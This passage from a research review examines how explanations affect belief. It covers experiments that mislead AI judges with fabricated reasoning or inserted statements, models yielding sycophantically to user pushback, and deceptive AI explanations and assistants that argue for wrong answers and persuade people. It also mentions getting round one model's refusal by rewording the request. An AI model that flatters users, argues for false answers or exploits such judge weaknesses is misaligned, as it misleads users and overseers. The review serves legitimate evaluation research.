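Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning chains directly. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They describe this as disrupting the chain's fluency, although each statement is fluent by itself and the insertions make the chain less coherent. To test the effect of factuality, they then made the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The next table shows how often judges accepted an answer when the statements came at the start of the reasoning. About 45% of the answers were right.

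| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true statements added | Four false statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Irrelevance had a much larger effect than falsehood. Adding irrelevant but true statements lowered acceptance by 4 to 30 points, whereas making those statements false changed it by between −13 and +5 points. Acceptance didn't consistently fall as more of the statements were made false. GPT-4o accepted about 8% of answers when two or three were false, but 23% when all four were. Position also mattered, as the true statements lowered GPT-4o's acceptance by only 9 points when they came at the end of the reasoning.

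A judge can become stricter without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers when almost half were right, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones because of a few harmless sentences. The published acceptance rates for this test combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether any judge became better at telling them apart.

The argument also didn't depend on the false statements. A judge might notice that the Earth doesn't orbit the Sun in 100 days and still miss a false step on which the answer depends. The test therefore shows limited sensitivity to stray errors, not the ability to find the flaw in a false mechanism.

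### Fake reasoning

In a third group of experiments, judges chose between two answers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested 17 models, ten of them reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Some questions were factual, and others came from datasets of preferences between two responses. In one set of tests, a short phrase that suggested reflection but had no content appeared between the two options. In another, both options were followed by a fabricated argument for the wrong one. The average results below are for chemistry, the factual subject in which the short phrases did the most harm.

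| | No added text | Short phrase | Fabricated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 78% correct | 71% | 41% |
| Reasoning models | 76% correct | 72% | 57% |

Fabricated reasoning made the standard models do worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The short phrases had a much smaller effect, which fits the JUPE controls, where text that didn't support the answer did little to help it.

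The short phrases lowered accuracy by about 6 points across all eight datasets, but this may not show that empty text can mislead judges. The wrong answer always came second in these tests, directly after the phrase, and the phrase may make judges favour whatever follows it. If so, it would have raised accuracy if the right answer had come second. Wang and colleagues note that the phrases push models towards the second option.

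They also conclude that reasoning models are generally more vulnerable than standard ones, but the accuracy figures don't clearly support this. With short phrases, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points for standard models and 5.5 for reasoning models. With fabricated reasoning in chemistry, standard models lost about twice as much accuracy as reasoning models. The conclusion rests mainly on how often the models made the same choice after the experimenters added a phrase, which was 84% of the time for standard models and 79% for reasoning models. All the models ran at a setting that introduces some randomness, so some choices would have changed on a second run even without the added phrase. The 5-point difference is hard to interpret without knowing how many.

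Wang and colleagues tried two remedies, a warning about superficial reasoning and a prompt to reflect. In the short-phrase tests on chemistry, both raised the reasoning models' accuracy, by 4 to 10 points. On a preference dataset about truthfulness, they had little effect on accuracy or lowered it. The largest reported loss for reasoning models was an average of 8 points, after the prompt to reflect, but almost all of it came from one of the ten models, o1-mini, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 20%. In tests with fabricated reasoning on the same dataset, the warning lowered the standard models' accuracy by up to 12 points but slightly raised the reasoning models' accuracy. As in the JUPE experiments, a prompt can help one judge and harm another, so developers would have to test it on the model they intend to use.

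### Newer judges and a missing test

None of these experiments includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and results for the newest judges they include are mixed. GPT-5 chose correctly in 83–94% of the chemistry comparisons with a short phrase added, but in only 58–64% of those with fabricated reasoning. Wang and colleagues don't report its accuracy without added text, so we don't know exactly how much accuracy it lost, but the fabricated reasoning clearly seems to have misled it.

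Plain justifications had less effect on newer judges. Cai and colleagues ran a second experiment on finding objects in everyday scenes, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Plain justifications lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 1.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 4 points each for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and an average of 20 points for the open judges. Luna also rejected only half as many right answers as before, so it became more lenient on this task despite its apparent immunity on the main set.

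The effects in practice could be smaller than in the JUPE experiments, because the judges hardly reasoned before giving a verdict, and more thorough reasoning might protect a strong model. The effects could also be larger, because the experiments usually presented the answer and the explanation as separate items. When the two formed one continuous response, as they do in most chatbot answers, explanations raised six open judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on the 100-point scale, instead of about 14.

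The JUPE explanations also differ from pseudo-mechanistic justifications because they mostly describe what an image supposedly shows, which a judge can in principle check by looking. With a false account of how a drug prevents sudden death, the judge has no such image to check. That might make the account more persuasive, or it might make a cautious judge less willing to rely on it, and we can't tell which from questions about images.

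Above all, no condition adds technical detail that is true and on topic but irrelevant to the argument, like the fact about the visual cortex in the tsunami example. The closest persuasive technique in JUPE produced "information-dense" explanations, but these still argued for the answer. They lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 14 points, hardly more than the 12.7 points for a plain justification. The true statements in the edited reasoning chains made judges much stricter, but a sentence about the Earth's orbit is so obviously out of place that it may look like a malfunction. A fact about the right organ or the right chemical would be much harder to recognise as irrelevant. To test whether such a fact helps a wrong answer, an experimenter would have to add it to otherwise unchanged explanations for both right and wrong answers.

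## Language models faced with false claims in technical prose

Besides grading answers, language models have to decide whether to believe a patient's record, a retrieved document or a user who disagrees with them. Experiments on these situations measure belief in a claim fairly directly. They show that a false argument can make a model abandon a correct answer, but that insisting on the false claim without an argument sometimes works even better. None of the experiments isolates the effect of including a mechanistic explanation.

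### False advice in doctors' notes

In the largest of these experiments, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues sent 20 language models more than 3.4 million queries containing false medical claims. (An announcement from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.)

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes three sources of claims. The first was a set of real hospital discharge notes, to each of which two physicians added one invented recommendation. One such recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. For the second, physicians selected 140 false claims from more than 760 forum posts. The third was a set of short invented cases. The basic prompt was an instruction to the model to identify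 any incorrect or fabricated medical information.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the forum posts. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that how a claim is written influences models more than whether it is correct.

The comparison can't show that, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. The forum claims were circulating health myths, such as ones about rectal garlic and mammograms, and the models' training data probably included many rebuttals of them. The physicians made up new claims for the notes, and these often sounded harmless, like the advice to avoid citrus fruit before a laboratory test. Some also briefly explained how the advice would work. The cold milk would "soothe" the symptoms, and dissolving a laxative in hot water would activate its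 ingredients. So the notes differed from the posts in register, in how familiar and plausible the claims were, and at least sometimes in whether the text explained how the advice works. To separate the effects of these differences, an experimenter would have to put the same claim into both kinds of text, with and without the explanation.

Trusting discharge notes somewhat more than internet forums is also sensible, since real notes surely contain less bad advice. The study measured how often models accepted false claims and recognised fallacies, but not how often they rejected true recommendations. The gap of 37 percentage points could therefore mean that models are more willing to accept any claim in clinical text, that they are worse at spotting errors in it, or both.

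The researchers also presented every claim with each of ten fallacious framings, most of which made the models less likely to accept the claim or made little difference. Saying that "many people" support the claim lowered acceptance from nearly a third of all cases to about an eighth. Two framings raised acceptance overall: an assertion that an experienced senior clinician confirms the claim, and a warning that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences. A circular framing raised acceptance slightly, but only in the invented cases.

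These framings are remarks about the claim, not explanations of how a treatment would work, so they are a poor guide to a mechanism's effect on persuasion. They do show that adding a reason doesn't automatically make a false claim more persuasive. A model told to look for misinformation may well treat an obviously bad argument as a warning sign.

Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while most with over 30 billion accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the most robust, accepting 10.6%. One medical model accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

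Newer models do well on a simpler test of technical text. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on definitions that the experimenters had falsified. All but one of the models rejected between 90% and 96% of them. The exception, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, rejected only 63%. It often identified the mistake but accepted the definition anyway, which looks more like a lenient criterion than an inability to tell correct definitions from false ones. However, these definitions came without any argument in their favour.

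### Arguments built on invented facts

A model that accepts a false claim may simply not know the truth. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, dealt with this problem in a benchmark called LoFa, short for "logical fallacy". It tests each model on each question in three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The test continues only if the answer is right (oxygen).
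2. The model reads a bare false claim, for example that the answer is silicon. The test ends if the model accepts it.
3. The model reads an argument for the false claim and answers the question again. If it keeps its answer, it gets a second argument and then a third.

The score is the share of the remaining cases where the model does not switch to the wrong answer. A model that becomes unsure counts as resisting.

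One program collected true facts from Wikipedia, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, invented plausible false claims. Ten AI writers, each assigned a different fallacy, then combined the two into arguments. This produced 19,492 arguments on 1,952 questions. The arguments on scientific questions are close to false mechanisms described in technical prose, but many of the questions aren't scientific, such as who will host the 2022 World Cup.

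The next table gives the share of cases where each model had switched to the wrong answer after up to three arguments, on one set of questions that people had typed into Google. Equivocation means using a word in two senses, and false cause means claiming a causal link that doesn't exist or misdescribing one that does.

| Model | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | False cause | Circular reasoning | Average of ten fallacies |
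|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 58% | 52% | 42% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 33% | 27% | 28% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81% | 19% | 16% | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 77% | 51% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 61% | 20% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 26% | 5% | 3% | 10% |

False-cause arguments are the closest to a pseudo-mechanistic justification, and they were less persuasive than the average fallacy for every model. Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better overall, but even the largest was persuaded by four out of five arguments that played on the meaning of a word. Shen and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as deferring to authority. That is true on this set of questions, but on the other three sets, appeals to authority persuaded GPT-4 in only 21–29% of cases.

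Why the models switched is less clear. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the fallacious structure of the arguments, because the models had not switched when given the bare claim. But the arguments also used invented evidence, and a model that accepts a user's facts might switch just as often if the argument from them were valid. The models were also given the bare claim only once before facing up to three arguments, so some of the switching may come from repetition. Two extra conditions would have helped a lot in separating these explanations: valid arguments from the invented facts, and the bare claim stated three more times.

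The models are also old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already dated when the experimenters queried the closed models between May and July 2025. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made it 7 to 13 percentage points more resistant to most fallacies, though not to appeals to authority. Models that reason by default may therefore do better than those in the table.

A smaller experiment compared bare claims with the same claims plus an explanation. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular myths about psychology were true, such as the belief that we use only 10% of our brains. They then gave the models a short passage explaining why each myth was supposedly true. The share of myths called true rose from 8% to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 22% to 65% for Llama 3.3 and from 24% to 41% for GPT-4o, but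 fell from 8% to 4% for Llama 4.

The rise depended on the content of the passage, since Gemini accepted only 10% of the myths when the passage was the top result of a web search. However, the prompt also contained an instruction to help answer the question "given the following information", which encourages reliance on the text. All 50 statements counted as false, so the experiment can't show whether the model became more willing to accept claims in general or less able to tell true claims from false ones.

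An AI model had written the passages on request. It refused for eight of the 50 myths, but complied after Koopman and Zuccon reworded the request. Because the model could explain any of the myths, its explanations carry almost no information about what is true, like those of the fluent author in the Bayes' rule example. Three of the four models nevertheless changed their verdicts a great deal.

### Reasons and flat insistence

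Models often give way when users push back on an answer. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much it depends on the reasons the user gives.

Kim and Khashabi had eight models answer multiple-choice questions on topics from everyday common sense to medicine. A simulated user then replied with a different answer, which came from another model. Any reasoning in the reply was what that other model had written while working on the question, not a deceptive argument written on request. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and the user's was right in the rest.

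This makes it possible to apply signal detection theory. The next table gives d′ and c, calculated from the average rates. Accepting a correct reply counts as a hit, and accepting an incorrect one counts as a false alarm.

| What the model saw | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other answer only | 16% | 32% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Answer with about half the reasoning | 34% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
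| Answer with the full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 0.77 | −1.08 |
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% | 0.64 | 0.18 |

In the first three rows, more reasoning made the models much more willing to accept the reply, but hardly any better at telling correct replies from incorrect ones. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in their model judges.

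Kim and Khashabi draw a more favourable conclusion. They subtract the share of right answers dropped from the share of wrong answers corrected, and this difference rises from 15 points with the answer only to 21 with full reasoning. But that favours a user who gives reasons only because half of the original answers were wrong. Suppose instead that a model starts with 90% of its answers right and that a user contradicts every one of them. At the rates in the table, 78% of its answers would be right after replies without reasoning, and only 56% after replies with full reasoning. (The real loss would probably be smaller, because Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed, and a model may defend its answers to easier questions more firmly.)

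The replies with more reasoning were also longer, so length may account for part of the effect. To test whether the quality of the reasoning mattered, Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both sides' reasoning on a 25-point scale in 319 cases. When the tested model kept its answer, its reasoning scored on average 2.6 points higher than the user's. When it switched, its reasoning scored 0.9 points lower. This suggests that better reasoning is more persuasive. However, the standard deviations of these differences were 6 to 7 points, so the scores only weakly predict the outcome of any single case, and Gemini may have given longer text higher scores.

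A user needs little reasoning to change a model's answer. "The answer should be C" gives the model no more information than the bare answer in the first row, yet it made models drop 76% of their right answers, compared with 16% for the bare answer. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual, assertive style. The task also differed, because the formal replies asked the model to weigh the new information against its earlier analysis. The flat statement did not, and a model could easily read it as an instruction. Under either explanation, a model that switches after reading a detailed false mechanism may have been responding mainly to the user's disagreement.

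All the models except GPT-4o mini were less likely to adopt the other answer when they saw both answers and their reasoning together and had to choose the more accurate one than when the same reasoning came from a user. On average, the eight models dropped 31% of their right answers when choosing between the two and 45% when responding to a user.

Fake citations may mislead models more than ordinary reasons do. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on questions about algebra and medicine, then challenged their answers with four increasingly elaborate objections. The simplest just called the answer wrong. The others added a claim to credibility, then a justification, and finally a citation with an abstract. Objections with a citation led to the most switches from right to wrong answers and the fewest from wrong to right, while the simplest objections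 led to the most from wrong to right.

Unlike Kim and Khashabi's results, this result looks like a loss of discriminability. But Llama 3 8B, the small model that wrote the evidence, did not see the original question. Its citations and abstracts for correct answers may have been so poor that they made the models less likely to accept those answers. Fanous and colleagues also found no significant difference between the types of objection for one of the three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

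### Nonsense in impressive vocabulary

The earliest evidence on how models respond to text that sounds deep but means nothing comes from *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023), which had models rate the profoundness of sentences such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated these sentences 3.70 on average, while people had rated them 2.56.

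GPT-4's ratings exceeded people's by about as much for mundane and motivational sentences as for nonsense, so it may just have been a generous rater. For most of the other models, the gap was larger for nonsense or occurred only there. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference, but showing it one or three examples brought its ratings of nonsense down to the human level. This also suggests that it was using the scale differently from people and was not completely unable to recognise nonsense. These models are all long out of date, and the finding is mainly of historical interest.

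BullshitBench v2, a newer test by Peter Gostev, is closer to technical prose. Its 100 incoherent questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics use real terminology and look legitimate. Three AI judges decide whether a model clearly objects, objects partially or answers as if the question made sense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%.

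The low scores don't necessarily mean that a model was fooled. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that a model that recognises the nonsense but tries to help anyway can get the same score as one that notices nothing. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then proposed a way to measure it, and all three judges gave it zero. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found explicit signs of recognition in only about 6% of the failing answers, though this method will miss some.

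This also affects the benchmark's most surprising result, that extra reasoning lowered many models' scores. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive instead of questioning it. Ashita Orbis argues that reasoning made many models write longer answers, in which objections are less prominent, and that the scoring rules penalise less prominent objections. Either account could be right. An objection that is hard to notice may be almost as bad as no objection for a user who acts on the answer.

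The benchmark has no sensible questions for comparison, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. It also has no plain-language versions of the same nonsense, so it can show that some models answer incoherent technical questions, but not that the technical vocabulary is the reason.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested how language models respond to irrelevant technical detail, although psychologists have run such tests on people since 2008. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and its design could draw on the studies above.

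Each claim needs five versions. Four are the ones used in the tsunami example (bare, circular, technical detail and mechanism), and the fifth adds irrelevant detail in plain words to the circular explanation. If the technical version mentions parents "whose visual cortex processes signals from the retina", the plain version could mention parents "whose eyes are open most of the day". Both additions are eight words long, true and about seeing, and neither supports the claim, so any difference in their effect would come from the technical content. The mechanism version should be no longer than either of these.

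True claims need the same five versions as false ones, because language models tend to call statements true whether or not they are. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* analysed 4,800 verdicts from eight models and found that this tendency is weaker in reasoning models than in other models, but still stronger than in people.

The claims should also be ones the models can't remember. One way is to take well-supported findings published after the models' training data ends and reverse each one to make the false claim. "The drug lowers blood pressure" would become "The drug raises blood pressure". This also gives every true claim a close false match. Writing a mechanism for the reversed claim should be easy.

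Experimenters should measure belief and satisfaction in separate conversations, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. They would ask the model in one conversation how likely the claim is to be true and whether to accept it, and in another how good the explanation is. They should present the text as coming from an unnamed source, because if it came from the user, sycophancy could outweigh every other effect, as the reaction to "The answer should be C" shows.

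The number of claims matters more than the number of models. An experiment would need about 1,400 true and 1,400 false claims per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in d′, assuming the acceptance rates of the invented reviewer in the signal detection example. Using the same claims in every version would reduce that number, as would using the models' probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts. The experimenters would probably need a model to draft the texts and specialists to check that the irrelevant details are irrelevant, since such details can easily give a useful hint, as in the anole lizard item. The test should include the strongest current models, because both model size and training have made large differences in the experiments so far.

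The evidence suggests two possible results. If models respond as people do, technical detail will raise their ratings of the explanation by perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation and hardly change their belief in the claim. If they respond like the judges in JUPE, which became slightly stricter when they read text that supported no particular answer, technical detail will make a circular explanation no more persuasive, or even less persuasive. In that case, the version with the full mechanism would be the main concern, especially if it raised belief in the reversed findings as much as in the real ones.

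## People who review AI answers with explanations

People accept more AI answers when the answers come with explanations. Whether the explanations also help them tell right answers from wrong ones depends a lot on what they already know and what they can check.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the photocopier idea to software. They had 30 people try a program that recommended meals with real explanations, empty ones or none. People reported about as much trust in the program with empty explanations as with real ones. But with roughly ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and trusting a program isn't the same as accepting a particular answer.

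### Exam answers that reviewers couldn't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The graduates knew enough mathematics and science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

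The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification, and arguments both for and against the answer.

The main measure was "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People who saw only answers accepted 57.3% of them, and 47.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. Since half of all the answers were wrong, these people accepted 0.573 × 0.473 ÷ 0.5, or 54.2%, of the wrong ones. The next table gives the acceptance rates for all five groups, with the d′ and c calculated from them.

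| Text beside the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

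In a study by Palod and colleagues, justifications raised people's acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4, and overall acceptance rose from 57.3% to 66.0%. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are right.

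False trust was also highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only an answer couldn't tell whether it was right. That is plausible, since a d′ of 0.16 is close to guessing, but it implies that the explanations helped.

The sample is too small to show whether discriminability improved or only the criterion shifted, which is what Cai and colleagues found in model judges. If all the judgments were independent, the standard error of a difference in d′ between two groups would be about 0.26. The largest gain, 0.41 for reasoning traces, is only 1.6 times that. The uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone. The rise in acceptance of right answers is about two standard errors for both traces and justifications.

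People's opinions were a poor guide to whether an explanation showed how the AI had reached its answer. In 83% of cases, they said that a justification helped them understand this, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the justifications from DeepSeek-R1's finished answers, so it could not have reported how R1 reached them.

Opinions were also a poor guide to accuracy. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and their verdicts were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and were right 67% of the time. (They rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.)

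### Arguments for and against the same answer

Palod and colleagues favour two-sided explanations, which they compare to asking a peer reviewer for both the strengths and the weaknesses of a paper. In their figures, people who saw either two-sided explanations or summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw no explanation, though summaries had a smaller effect. The paper wrongly describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that did this. Reasoning traces also produced a slightly higher d′ than two-sided explanations, but the difference is well within what chance could produce.

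Two-sided justifications look better when compared with one-sided ones. People who read both sides accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often, and right answers 6 points less often, than people who read one side. Most of the difference seems to come from being stricter about accepting any answer, though they may also have been slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the result holds up in a larger sample, showing both sides might still be useful to an overseer for whom accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

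One published example suggests why the gain in discriminability might be small. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the argument for its answer went through the standard solution. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half or getting a sign wrong, but the answer contained none of them. A model can write warnings like these about any calculation. They may make a reader more cautious, but they give almost no evidence of whether this calculation is wrong. An objection that identified an error would be far more useful, and debate is meant to get models to produce such objections.

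Two-sided explanations might make reviewers who know the subject less accurate. When people said they knew the answer immediately, their verdicts were right 80% of the time without an explanation and 61.5% of the time with a two-sided one. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, two-sided explanations raised accuracy from 46.7% to 56.7%. Lists of imaginary mistakes might have made the people who knew the answer doubt correct solutions. However, the 61.5% may come from as few as 13 judgments.

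### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, imagine a chatbot answering that vaccine production is to blame for the climate crisis because "lyophilization and chromatography" give off carbon monoxide. This is a clear example of a pseudo-mechanistic justification. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either causes significant greenhouse gas emissions.

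Their experiment had 589 participants and used explanations that were more ordinary. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a true-or-false label, and others also saw a reason. GPT-3 had written one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines by completing a sentence that began "This is true because" or "This is false because".

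A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. The explanation made a clear difference, but the label accounted for more than two-thirds of the total increase. Kim and Khashabi found much the same in language models, which often yielded to insistence without supporting reasons.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and it doesn't show that lies are more convincing than the truth. If people started out better than chance, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive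 one.

The result on logic is more informative. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if the label would have to be true whenever the explanation was. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one, a difference about as large as the average increase in belief from deceptive explanations. By this definition, the fact about the visual cortex is an invalid explanation for the tsunami claim, because the fact can be true while the claim is false. A false mechanism that would produce the effect if it existed is much closer to valid. The finding therefore fits the evidence from psychology that a mechanism raises belief in a claim more than irrelevant technical detail does.

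Neither reflective thinking nor knowledge clearly protected people. Those who did better on reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were not significantly more resistant to deceptive feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so it may have made them feel better informed.

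### Length, detail, sources and contradictions

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, based on the explanation that came with it. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that had the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Longer explanations also raised ratings in the neuroscience experiments.

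Changing the explanations could also help. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers indicate fairly well how likely it is to be right, but users don't normally see them. Steyvers and colleagues had models open their explanations with wording that matched these probabilities. People then estimated more realistically how likely the answers were to be right, and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the Bayes' rule example, because "I'm not sure" is very informative when it appears mainly on doubtful answers.

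In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI responses separately. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. A detailed response contained at least two citations, two key facts and two statistics, while a sparse one contained one citation and one fact. The wording was hedged, neutral or assertive.

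| Change in the response | Extra movement towards the AI's position | Odds of switching sides |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instead of sparse | 3.7 points | 2.4 times as high |
| Neutral instead of hedged | 5.8 points | 2.1 times as high |
| Assertive instead of hedged | 3.4 points | No significant change |

Detail therefore persuaded people even when expressed confidence was about the same. Assertive wording was no more persuasive than neutral wording, and possibly less. But the AI was always right about the factual claims, so anyone who always agreed with it would have had a perfect score. The experiment can't show whether detail makes wrong answers equally persuasive. It also varied the amount of evidence, not whether the text explained how a cause produces its effect.

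*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did include wrong answers. The researchers first had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it". In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose answers came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

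| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

Sources are one of the few features in this research that moved reliance in the right direction for both correct and incorrect answers. They give people something outside the explanation to check it against. This benefit depends on the sources being real and relevant, and on people opening them, which participants in an earlier study rarely did.

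People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This evidence is weaker, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those answers may have been less believable for other reasons. Still, it is consistent with what Danry and colleagues found about invalid arguments. Readers who know nothing about a subject can still notice that an explanation is incoherent, but this doesn't help them detect a false mechanism that is described coherently.

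People who saw an explanation were also more confident in their own answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, which could make errors harder to catch. A follow-up question is one of the simplest ways to expose a mechanism that doesn't work. One would expect both effects if the explanation made people feel that nothing was missing, as jargon did for readers of circular explanations.

### Assistants that argue for an assigned answer

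In the experiments above, people read an explanation but couldn't reply to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people question an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and each had two possible answers.

The third of their four experiments is the most useful here because it compared arguments with bare answers. Its 420 participants first answered 30 questions alone, then received advice on five of them, either in a conversation of up to five minutes with GPT-4.5 or in a single message stating "the correct answer". On the last of the five, which the participant had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

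The conversation persuaded 42% of people to give up their right answer, compared with 17% for the bare message. The assistant's reasons don't account for all of that difference, because a conversation also allows flattery and repeated pressure. The descriptions differed too. The instructions called the bare message a hint from an "experimental AI assistant", while people in conversations had heard only about an "advisor".

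The assistant's record mattered only if people learned the correct answer after each question. The next table shows how often people switched to the wrong answer on the last question.

| Experience with the first four questions | Conversation | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Assistant always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Assistant always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
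| Assistant always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right. This is a problem for oversight, where feedback is often unavailable. In the Jones experiments, trust also seemed to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

The conversations were not purely misleading, however. On the first four questions, people without feedback who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer at these rates:

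| Form of advice | Assistant argued for the right answer | Assistant argued for the wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 |
| Bare answer | 25% | 32% | −0.21 |

In this study, arguments made people more willing to accept advice and much better at telling good advice from bad. The analysis was exploratory, and each person talked to an assistant that was either always right or always wrong, so some may have noticed a pattern over the four conversations. But the result shows that discussing an answer can help people tell whether it is right, which was less clear for the static explanations of exam answers.

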